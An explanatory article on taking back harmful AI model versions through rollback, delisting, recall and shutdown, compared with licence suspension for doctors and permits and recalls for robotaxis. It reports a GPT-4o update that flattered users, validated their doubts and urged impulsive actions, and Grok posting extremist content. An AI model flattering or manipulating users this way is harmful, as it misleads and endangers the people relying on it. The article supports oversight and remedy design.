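# Recall, rollback and delisting of harmful AI model versions

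## What it means to take back a model version

Taking back a model version means stopping the use of one release of an AI model, or repairing it, after it is found to cause harm. For example, a chatbot may encourage a user's delusions, a medical program may miss a tumour, or a model may give working instructions for a weapon. The company that runs the model often acts alone, within hours or days. In other cases, an app store removes the product, an authority orders it off the market, or the company signs a settlement with duties that last for years. Much of the law on the subject developed for physical goods such as toys and pacemakers, and its terms often refer to an object that a customer can send back.

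AI models also change far more often than pacemakers do. GPT-4o, for some time the main model behind ChatGPT, had five major updates in its first year there, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The name stayed the same, so anyone who wanted to take back "GPT-4o" had to specify which version.

### The parts of a version

A model version consists of weights, a system prompt, safeguards and settings. The weights are the numbers that training produces. They are the model itself, and anyone who has them can run it. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Safeguards are components outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks some requests, and the operator can change them without retraining the model. Settings include how long the model reasons before it answers.

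Training new weights takes the most work. For each update of GPT-4o, OpenAI trained a base model on examples of good responses and then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April 2025 update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. No single instruction had caused this behaviour, so OpenAI could not fix it by deleting one. It reduced the effect by editing the system prompt and then returned to the previous version.

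A few words in a system prompt can also change a model's behaviour. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, unless the task required more, 100 words in a final response. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss. When engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop, and the company deleted the instruction four days after its release, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Two other changes that spring involved no new instructions. One lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and the other contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, so that Claude seemed forgetful. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*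 (2026) confirmed that the weights had not changed and that none of this affected customers who called the same models through the API, the interface by which other programs use a model. Claude Code users and API customers were therefore using different versions with the same weights.

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, published extremist posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reproduced an explanation from Grok's account that attributed the posts to three lines of instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend the politically correct and another about matching the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said the cause was an update "independent of the underlying language model" that had been active for 16 hours, NDTV reported.

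That separation is probably too clean. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed out in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that such models first train on unfiltered online data, and thought the changes had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content. If Hall is right, the instructions drew out something the weights could already produce, and deleting them did not remove that ability. Which part of a version is at fault therefore matters a great deal, because a bad line in one product's prompt harms that product's users and the operator can delete it quickly, while a fault in the weights affects every product that uses them.

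### Who controls the copies

Most people use a model on its maker's servers, through a website or the API. The weights stay on machines the company controls, so a change there can reach every user without any action from them. A phone app usually just connects to those servers, so the app's maker can swap the model without changing anything on the phone. If the app store drops the app, new downloads stop, but copies already on phones keep working for as long as the servers accept their requests.

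Cloud companies also resell models to their own business customers, sometimes from their own data centres. The developer then needs the reseller's cooperation to switch a version off. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, after which each person who has a copy controls that copy.

### Rollback, delisting, withdrawal, recall, correction

In a *rollback*, the operator replaces the current version with an earlier one. In a *delisting*, a distributor, such as an app store or a site that hosts models, stops offering the product. A *withdrawal* ends the offer to new users but does not affect existing users. A *recall* applies to versions that users already have, which may be returned, disabled or repaired. A *correction* repairs a product where it is, for instance through a software update.

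Lawmakers in different places define recall differently. Under the European Union's general law on consumer products, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a recall aims to get a product back from the consumer, while a withdrawal aims to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. A chatbot can't be sent back like a physical product, so under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a recall can also mean taking an AI system out of service or disabling its use.

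US medical law defines a recall even more broadly. The eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, defines it as any removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers unlawful and would take legal action against, such as by seizing it.

Suppose a company sells an AI program for reading chest X-rays to one hospital in Lyon and another in Chicago, and both run it on their own computers. Version 4 misses some collapsed lungs because its threshold was badly chosen, and the FDA considers this a violation. The name of the remedy depends on what the company does and where.

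| What the company does | Lyon, under the AI Act | Chicago, under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sends both hospitals a software update that repairs the threshold | Bringing the system into conformity, not a recall | Correction, and therefore a recall |
| Disables version 4 on both hospitals' computers | Recall | Recall |
| Stops selling version 4 but leaves the hospitals' copies running | Withdrawal | Not in itself a recall |

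These terms are most likely to be confused when the fix is a software update. *Article 20* of the EU AI Act, which covers corrective action for high-risk systems, lists bringing a system into conformity separately from withdrawing, disabling or recalling it. It also lists disabling separately from recall, but Article 3 includes disabling in its definition of recall, so switching off a system in the EU could be called either. In the US, the FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a recall does not always mean users must stop using a device or return it, so a hospital could receive a recall notice for a program it may keep using.

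Even under US rules, not every update counts as a recall. If version 4 had met all requirements and the update only made it faster, the company would not have to report the update under the eCFR rule on device corrections. Recalls and enhancements are hard enough to tell apart that the FDA published guidance on the difference, *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014). European readers would also take the American term "market withdrawal" for something more serious than it is. It covers removals or corrections for a minor violation or for none, such as normal stock rotation.

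### From throttling to shutdown

A company that controls its servers has many options short of removal. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early systematic account of them from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. It adapts incident response from cybersecurity to "frontier" models, meaning highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

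The paper sorts twenty measures into five groups. A developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones. It can cap the number of requests or outputs in a given time. It can restrict the model's abilities, for instance by filtering outputs, or prohibit certain uses, such as high-stakes ones. The last group is shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and may include a ban on re-release until independent reviewers approve.

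Developers can combine these measures. In one example, someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps access open for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has solved the problem. Rollback is a fallback for customers here and is not a separate group of measures. O'Brien and colleagues also noted that rollback has a weakness, because a company may have to pull earlier versions too if it cannot tell whether they share the fault.

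O'Brien and colleagues argued for a graded set of measures because shutting a model down can do harm. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors, and in some industries it could lead to deaths. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica within three days, before many businesses depended on either. The researchers worried that companies would hesitate longer over a model that more businesses relied on. But partial measures can also fail. In another of their scenarios, attackers find ways around a model's filters faster than the company can patch them, and the company eventually removes all access. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which described the same measures as a spectrum, added that they depend on thresholds set in advance and on continuous logging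 and monitoring.

The framework applies only where the developer, or another party upstream of the user, controls access. For models that anyone can download, O'Brien and colleagues judged the restrictions "largely unenforceable". Their first recommendation to developers was therefore to keep control of access, and to take care where partner companies hold the weights. In *Deployment corrections*, a short summary of the work, O'Brien (2024) went further and suggested that policymakers could require frontier developers to keep such control. Taken literally, such a requirement would rule out publishing the weights of frontier models.

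### Four questions for every remedy

The same four questions apply to remedies as different as a prompt edit and a court order: who can start them, how fast they work, how complete they are, and on what terms the version returns.

The *trigger* for taking back a model version is the person or body with the power to act, together with the evidence they need. People low in an organisation can hold this power. On Toyota's production line, any worker can pull a cord to halt production, which O'Brien and colleagues offered as a model of shared authority. In one of their scenarios, a written plan allows the head of a security team to shut down a misbehaving model while the chief executive is asleep.

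The time it takes to take back a model version has three parts. *Detection time* runs from the first release of the harmful version until someone notices the harm, *decision time* from then until someone decides to act, and *execution time* from the decision until the action is complete. OpenAI began releasing its flattering GPT-4o update on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear to the company. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday started the rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Detection therefore took two to three days, the decision less than a day, and execution about a day.

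How completely a harmful version is taken back depends on the *remaining copies*, the instances of it that still run after the remedy is finished. A rollback can leave almost none on a company's own servers, but it does not affect weights that others hold.

Conditions for *reinstatement* set out when a withdrawn model can return to service. O'Brien and colleagues wanted extensive testing before re-release, ideally with outside auditors, and an "extremely high bar" for any model found capable of catastrophic failure. They also saw that a developer may feel commercial pressure to bring a dangerous model back early, because service contracts often guarantee a minimum uptime, if those contracts make no exception for emergencies.

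### Counting the harm

Speed and completeness together determine how many harmful outputs reach users. A rough formula, with times in days, is:

harmful outputs = daily uses × harm rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

The harm rate is the share of uses that produce a harmful output. Once the remedy is complete, the remaining copies add to the total every day:

further harmful outputs per day = daily uses × share of use on remaining copies × harm rate

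Suppose people use a model 10 million times a day and 1 use in 10,000 does harm. That makes 1,000 harmful outputs a day. If it takes three days to detect the problem, one to decide to withdraw the model and one to withdraw it, the total is 5,000. If 5% of use then continues on remaining copies, they add 50 harmful outputs a day, which doubles the total after 100 days.

With these numbers, halving the detection time prevents 1,500 harmful outputs, while halving the execution time prevents only 500. A stopgap can prevent more than a faster rollback. If a prompt edit at the start of the last day stops nine-tenths of that day's harmful outputs, it prevents 900.

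The formula treats use as constant until execution ends, when it drops all at once. In practice a company moves its traffic over gradually, and if it did so evenly over the last day, the total would be nearer 4,500. The harm rate may not be constant either, since it can rise once users tell each other how to get a harmful answer. The formula also leaves out the harm that removal does to people who rely on the version.

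It also gives every harmful output the same weight, which is reasonable for clumsy code but badly wrong for the gravest cases. O'Brien and colleagues observed that if a user has already received a pathogen design and circulated it widely, that incident can no longer be contained, and new restrictions can only prevent the next one.

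## Suspending and revoking a professional's licence

Doctors, lawyers and many other professionals need a licence to work, and a regulator can suspend or revoke it if they do harm. People may come to harm during an investigation, but the accusation may turn out to be false. These regulators have long faced this difficulty, which also arises with AI models. Medicine has some of the most developed procedures. In the United States, each state licenses its own doctors through a medical board. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps one national register and investigates complaints. The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service (MPTS), which works separately from the GMC's investigators, holds the hearings.

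### From complaint to hearing

Anyone can complain to the Medical Board of California about a doctor. A hospital must tell the board when it removes or restricts a doctor's privileges (permission to treat patients there) for medical reasons. Insurers must report larger malpractice settlements.

A complaint unit first decides whether a case deserves investigation, and it closes most cases at this stage. The Medical Board of California (2025) reports that it received 9,707 complaints in the year to June 2025 and that its complaint unit closed 7,584. The unit found too little evidence in 1,601 of the closed complaints, had no jurisdiction over 1,586 and saw no violation in 1,489. It closed another 1,439 because the complainant did not respond.

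In this first stage, staff took an average of 10 days to open a complaint and 155 days to process it in the complaint unit in the second quarter of 2025, according to the Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2025). If a case goes further, investigators gather medical records and interview the doctor, and a medical expert gives an opinion on the care. The state attorney general's office files formal charges. The doctor can settle or go before an administrative law judge, who hears the evidence and proposes a decision to a panel of board members. California requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases.

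The British procedure, by contrast, focuses on whether a doctor is fit to practise now. Two case examiners, one of them a doctor, can close a case, issue a warning, agree restrictions with the doctor under investigation or send the case to a tribunal. The tribunal decides which facts are more likely than not to be true, and then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is currently impaired. It chooses a sanction only if it finds impairment. A doctor who made a grave mistake three years ago and has since retrained may be found fit to practise. For a model version, the equivalent question is whether the version on offer today still has the fault.

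### Suspension before a hearing

Regulators can act sooner if a doctor seems dangerous. In California, an administrative law judge can issue an interim suspension order. The judge can do so without notice if serious injury to the public seems likely before the doctor can respond, but must then hold a hearing within 20 days.

Two US Supreme Court cases set out when a government may suspend a licence first and hear the person afterwards. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a harness-racing horse in New York tested positive for a drug after a race. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, was responsible, and officials suspended his licence for 15 days without a hearing. The Court accepted suspending him before a hearing, because the test gave officials good grounds and the state had a strong interest in honest racing. But the law set no deadline for the later hearing and gave the racing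 board up to 30 days after it to decide, so Barchi could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. The Court therefore found a violation of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) set a rough limit on how long a "prompt" hearing and decision can take. A grand jury had indicted a bank president, James Mallen, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the agency suspended him from the bank. The law required a hearing within 30 days of a request and a decision within 60 days after the hearing. The Court unanimously upheld this timetable. It weighed how badly delay would hurt Mallen, why the agency needed the time, and how likely it was that the suspension was a mistake. It gave the indictment heavy weight in judging the likelihood of a mistake, because an independent body had already found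 probable cause.

UK tribunals can suspend a doctor for up to 18 months while an investigation continues, with a first review within six months. Only a court can extend this interim suspension. In imposing it, tribunals assess the risk to the public and do not decide whether the allegations are true. An interim suspension can last longer than a final one, which a tribunal can set at no more than 12 months at a time.

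A harmful model version would often be an easier case than either Barchi's or Mallen's. Engineers can run the same prompt through an identical copy a thousand times and count the failures, so the interim evidence could be stronger than a single urine sample. A company could also rerun the test within hours to contest the result, which would make a prompt hearing more practical. But a laboratory test may miss faults that users have experienced only in long conversations or with particular patients.

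### Sanctions and the way back

Few complaints end with the loss of a licence. Pennsylvania's medical board closed 18,447 cases between 2021 and 2025, and figures from the Pennsylvania Department of State list 102 suspensions and 17 revocations in the same years, or about 1 for every 155 closed cases. Doctors voluntarily surrendered another 108 licences, often to leave practice without a contested hearing, and including them brings the figure to about 1 in 81. The board also issued 125 reprimands and put 87 doctors on probation. The mix of outcomes in Texas is similar, though the rates may not be. At one meeting in October 2025, the state's medical board disciplined 21 doctors, of whom two lost their licences and four surrendered them (Texas Medical Board, 2025).

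Probation lets a doctor keep working under conditions such as supervision, further training or drug tests. The Medical Board of California (2026) reported that 540 licensees were on probation on 1 July 2026. Staff had recently issued seven orders to stop practising and ten citations to doctors who broke their conditions. Six earlier petitions to revoke a doctor's probation had led to four licence revocations, one surrender and one further term of probation. The conditions have some force because the board can remove the licence without building an entirely new case.

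Boards publish their sanctions, so a patient can look up a doctor by name. US boards also report them to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals and other boards consult but patients cannot search. In California a doctor can ask a court to overturn the decision. In the UK the doctor has 28 days to appeal, and the sanction normally takes effect after that period unless the tribunal orders it to start at once.

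A revoked licence can sometimes be restored. California doctors can petition for reinstatement after some years, and UK doctors struck off by a tribunal must wait five years to apply. Applicants have to persuade the regulator that it is now safe for them to return. Pennsylvania's board granted 143 reinstatements and denied 11 between 2021 and 2025, a success rate of 93%. This probably overstates how easily disciplined doctors return. Reinstatements outnumbered suspensions and revocations combined, so the count must include people who lost their licences before 2021 or for other reasons. Doctors with hopeless cases may also never apply.

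Lawyers face similar penalties, but in England and Wales their regulator licenses law firms as well as individual solicitors. If the Solicitors Regulation Authority suspects dishonesty, it can close a firm and take control of its files and clients' money. This protects clients whose lawyer stops work in the middle of a case. Users who depend on a withdrawn model version would need comparable protection, such as access to their records and a substitute.

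### Repeat harm and doctors who move

Removing a licence stops a doctor from practising lawfully, but most discipline is milder, and the evidence that milder sanctions prevent further harm is weak. *Sanctions and Recidivism* (Grant and Alfred, 2007) found that doctors disciplined by US boards were far more likely than other doctors to be disciplined later. This does not prove that the sanctions failed, because boards discipline doctors who already have problems and then watch them more closely, and no one can observe what those doctors would have done without a sanction. But it suggests that a reprimand or probation alone should not reassure a doctor's future patients.

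Boards also discipline doctors at different rates and can fall behind on cases. *Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) found that annual rates of discipline differed fourfold between states. Doctors in one state seem unlikely to be four times as dangerous as those in another, so some of the gap must come from the boards. Pennsylvania's board opened 4,191 cases in 2021 and closed 2,332, though in 2025 it closed more than it opened.

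A doctor with licences in several states can lose one and keep working under another until the second board acts. The data bank exists partly to close this gap, and four of the 21 Texas orders concerned findings by peer reviewers or other states. But the second board has to notice the report, then open and decide its own case, which takes more time.

### One doctor and many copies

A doctor who sees 20 patients each working day and seriously mistreats 1 in 100 would harm about 22 people during the 155 days (about 110 working days) that a Californian complaint spends in the complaint unit. The hypothetical model version from the previous section, with its 1,000 harmful outputs a day, would produce 155,000 in the same period. Procedures that are tolerable for one person are far too slow for software on this scale.

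If one hospital finds a fault in a model version, that is good evidence about the copies elsewhere, because they all have the same weights, provided they also use the same prompt, safeguards and settings. An inquiry into one doctor reveals little about colleagues, who make different mistakes. If the operator controls the servers, it can also stop every copy with one decision. But while colleagues can usually take a suspended doctor's patients, a hospital that relies on one model version for a whole task may lose the ability to do that task everywhere at once.

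Revoking a licence works largely because professionals need one before they can practise. Once a board revokes a doctor's licence, no hospital in that state can lawfully employ the person as a doctor, and the board does not have to find each employer. Most AI model versions have no similar permission to revoke, so an authority that wants a version off the market must rely on another law or on whoever controls the copies. Robotaxi permits are among the exceptions.

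A doctor remains the same person after retraining, with the same name and record, whereas retraining a model's weights produces a different version, which may keep the old fault, lose it or gain a new one. The threat of suspension also deters a doctor who needs an income. Suspending a model version can only deter the people who run the company, so the company has to lose something its managers care about.

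### Version, family or company

In the chest X-ray example, version 4 of the program missed collapsed lungs. The company could release version 5 with a better threshold but train it on the same badly labelled images. If the regulator had licensed only version 4 and then suspended it, the company could still sell version 5, with the same fault, the next day.

Licensing each version would at least be precise, and each new release would need its own approval. But GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, and editing a system prompt also creates a new version. If a board had to approve every change, a company might have to leave a harmful version running while it waited for approval of an urgent repair. Exempting small changes would shorten the wait, but a few words in a prompt can change how a model behaves, as Anthropic discovered with Claude Code.

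A licence for a whole model family would cover a faulty version's successor. But suspending or revoking it would also withdraw harmless versions, and "family" is hard to define because two versions may share weights, training data or only a brand name.

The company is easier to identify, and it can pay fines and compensate patients. But removing its licence would stop every service it runs, including good ones, so a regulator may hesitate, much as O'Brien and colleagues feared that developers would hesitate to shut down a model many businesses rely on. Licensing companies also fails to address faults from further up the supply chain. If three medical companies build on one developer's general-purpose model and a board suspends the first, the other two can go on using the same weights, just as a suspended doctor might keep practising in another state.

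A workable scheme would probably combine these by licensing the company and attaching conditions to each version and use. The regulator could then order the company to withdraw one version, let its other services keep running, and require proof that the replacement does not have the same fault.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

Researchers and legislators have started to propose licences for AI that treats patients. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) argued that large language models do not fit the FDA's system for medical software. The agency had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying a lung lesion. A language model can do many tasks, and different companies may build it, adapt it and add features.

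*U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, Penn LDI, describes a licensing scheme that copies the stages of a medical career. A model would pass technical tests, equivalent to board examinations, and then work under supervision in selected hospitals, as a resident doctor does. A new federal digital licensing board would oversee the framework. The model would be licensed for particular functions, patients and degrees of autonomy, and would take updated tests every year.

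Discipline follows the same pattern. Digital boards would take complaints and could put a model on probation, order a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. They would keep a public database of disciplined models and the plans to correct them. A hospital committee could also deactivate a model that fell below local standards. This is likely to be the fastest part of the scheme, because the hospital sees the results first and can act without a state hearing, but its decision would protect only its own patients.

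In April 2026 Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel made a similar proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for AI that acts without human supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI that the system should score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians review its work. Its licence would cover a specific job and setting. A model in a rural clinic might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. Bergman also criticised a White House plan for voluntary review of some of the most powerful models before release. Bergman argued that such a review examines the model, but "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning that the danger to patients depends on how and where people use it.

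The Cicero Institute, a policy group started by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would license the company instead. Its model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would create a new type of healthcare provider, a "corporate or legal entity" that delivers care through AI. At the highest level, this provider could diagnose and prescribe without a human checking each case. A bill in the Iowa Legislature used the same definition. Earlier versions failed in Iowa and Idaho in 2026.

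| Proposal | What the licence covers | Who grants it | Evidence before a full licence | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, for approved functions | Federal digital board | Technical tests, supervised pilot | Tests every year, reports on performance |
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | An AI system, for one job in one setting | Federal office | Medical examinations, supervised cases | Renewal every one or two years, monitoring |
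| Cicero Institute | A company and its clinical AI services | State licensing director | Normally two provisional years, results at least as good as human care | Annual reports, reports of adverse events |

Version 2.0 of the Cicero bill, from August 2026, lets the state's licensing director suspend a company if its data show "model drift" or worse safety results. Because the reports are annual, a fall in performance a week after one report could go unreported for almost a year, unless the company reports an adverse event first. The bill makes every suspension a contested case under the state's administrative procedure law and has no emergency procedure of its own. Many states' general laws allow emergency suspensions, so the speed would depend on where the company operates. The bill also sets no conditions for reinstating a suspended company.

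One useful provision requires companies to keep a record of each version they use, including its weights, decision logic and prompts, for two years. Investigators could then rerun the version that treated a particular patient, which no medical board can do with a doctor. But the rule exempts components the company cannot inspect, and names general-purpose language models from other suppliers as an example. A company that builds on someone else's model could therefore leave the weights out of its record, even if the fault is in them.

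On some points, the bill constrains the regulator more than the applicant. The director has 90 days to decide on a complete application, with 30 more if it needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, a company that swears it meets the requirements receives a provisional licence for up to another 90 days. Any general rule that materially restricts these providers needs a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and evidence of a risk to patients. No other licensing board could restrict the lawful use of the providers' services.

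### Objections and replies

Doctors have objected most strongly to the idea that software could be a practitioner. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which it describes in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. An AMA framework from October 2026 uses the word "licensure", but to mean permission to use an AI system in a defined clinical role. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), by the physician Azra Bihorac, contrasts the licensing of doctors with the Cicero bill. A board can examine and discipline a doctor and ask for an explanation. Under the bill, the state can fine the company or revoke its licence, but software makes the decision, and the company's medical director is not automatically liable for it.

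The Cicero Institute replies that patients without a doctor are already suffering. It argues that people will use medical AI anyway, and that a licence would at least require insurance, reporting and a named official who answers to the state. That is a fair argument for some form of regulation, but it does not justify giving a company a licence automatically because an official missed a deadline.

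Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, objected to the analogy because an AI agent is a product that a company sells for profit, and because it can affect more people in a day than any clinician (summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?*, 2026). Regulators should therefore check the seller's claims independently and control the conditions of use. An agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs may be safe when a doctor recommends it, but riskier if anyone can use it without a recommendation. Bressman's and Bergman's schemes address part of this objection, because they limit a licence to particular functions and degrees of supervision. They do less to address the problem of scale, since a medical board's complaint procedure would still be slow.

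An editorial on the Bressman proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, raised the practical problems of deciding who is responsible for a model and finding regulators with enough expertise. Bressman and colleagues would make developers liable as a model's autonomy increases, and the supervising clinician and hospital liable when the model performs higher-risk functions or has a restricted licence. They would leave assessment before sale to the FDA so that developers do not face 50 state authorities. Bergman would pay for a federal office with fees from developers. Bressman and colleagues also suggest that state medical boards could handle discipline, but these boards already struggle with complaints about people.

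Even the passing mark is uncertain. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for a program that detects sepsis, and said no one knew. Comparing a program with the average doctor does not settle the question, because all copies of one model version may miss the same kind of patient. Doctors with the same accuracy will tend to miss different patients, so one may catch what another missed. Testing subgroups separately would help, and the Cicero bill allows regulators to do this but does not require it.

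Licensing could also make removal harder. In *Barchi*, the state could not take away the trainer's licence without fair procedure. If a state licenses AI companies, they will have similar rights and can afford good lawyers to enforce them. Companies should still get a hearing, but any licensing law for AI needs an emergency suspension that takes effect first, with a prompt review afterwards.

### The Utah prescribing pilot

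Utah has instead tried waiving its rules for a limited time. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws did not technically allow this, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it, and in the third, doctors check a random sample. The AI cannot start new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled drugs, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The phases resemble a doctor's training and gradual move to independence, but the AI does not receive a licence at the end.

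The state can end the arrangement far more easily than it could revoke a licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows either side to terminate "at any time, and for any reason". The company then loses its protection from the ordinary rules. Because the agreement guarantees Doctronic so little, the company would probably have a weak claim to a hearing before termination. Termination would not itself switch off the software or cancel 90-day renewals that patients already had.

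The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal requires a clinician to look for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the medicine no longer works (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the call. State officials refused the next day, writing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. The state's AI office kept the power to modify or cancel the pilot.

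The consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension in May, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The results so far partly support the state's decision. After about three months, officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and a doctor disagreed, reviewers rated the risk no higher than minor to moderate. But testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and the first phase cannot show how safe the AI would be without a doctor checking every answer.

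The pilot was still in that phase in November, Tanner reported. The state had gone further in October, when it approved an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

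## Permits and recalls for self-driving software

California requires companies to have a permit to run cars without human drivers, and the state can suspend the permit if the software does harm. Federal law treats the same software as motor vehicle equipment, and a company that finds a safety defect in it must recall it. Driving software is therefore one of the few kinds of AI subject to both licensing and recall.

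### The state permit and the federal recall

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, meaning offering the cars to the public. In 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a safety driver and six had received permits to test without one, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a deployment permit.

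To get a permit, a company has to convince the California DMV through testing that its software poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. The DMV can revoke the permit if it later finds such a risk or an "imminent hazard". The rules do not define unreasonable risk, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. This leaves companies unsure what they must prove, but it also lets the DMV act on dangers that the rules' writers did not foresee. Regulations from April 2026 added broader data reporting and more enforcement tools. They also allow for emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and stay out of, and a company whose cars break this rule risks a restriction or suspension, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A second state body, the Public Utilities Commission, has overlapping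 jurisdiction over robotaxis, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, issues no comparable permit. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects once the vehicles are on the road. If a defect threatens safety, the manufacturer must report it and repair it free of charge. For software, the repair is usually an over-the-air (wireless) update.

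### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. It moved another 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to a letter from the California Department of Motor Vehicles to Cruise, reported by The Drive.

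Cruise later told NHTSA that its collision detection software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road.

Cruise met DMV officials the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the company did not disclose the car's second movement, and officials learned of it from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said there was "no set time" for the suspension. Like the emergency suspension of a doctor, it came before any hearing. KQED reported that Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning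 and said it would stop all driverless operations in San Francisco.

The decision came 22 days after the crash, although stopping the cars then took very little time. The DMV complained that Cruise's omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars. If that is right, even a regulator that can act at once may be slow when the company holds the evidence.

Within three days of California's order, Cruise also grounded its driverless cars in other states, where the order did not apply, as Hull and Welch reported in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (2023).

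On 7 November, 36 days after the crash, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). NHTSA noted that the company had sent an update to its supervised test cars and was to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*). At a million miles a month across its cars, that would be one every ten months to eight years.

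A fault this rare might not have justified a long suspension by itself, but the DMV had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which a software update could not resolve. The DMV had further reason for concern because NHTSA was examining two other reports of crashes with pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The recall did not restore the permits. Cruise restarted operations with safety drivers on 14 May 2024, and in August it recalled the software that 1,194 vehicles had used before that date, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The lost permits were probably only one reason, but they had kept Cruise from earning money in its main market for more than a year.

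### How a vehicle recall works

Tesla's December 2023 recall of Autopilot shows the federal procedure from beginning to end. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it, so it does not need a driverless permit and the recall was the main safety remedy available.

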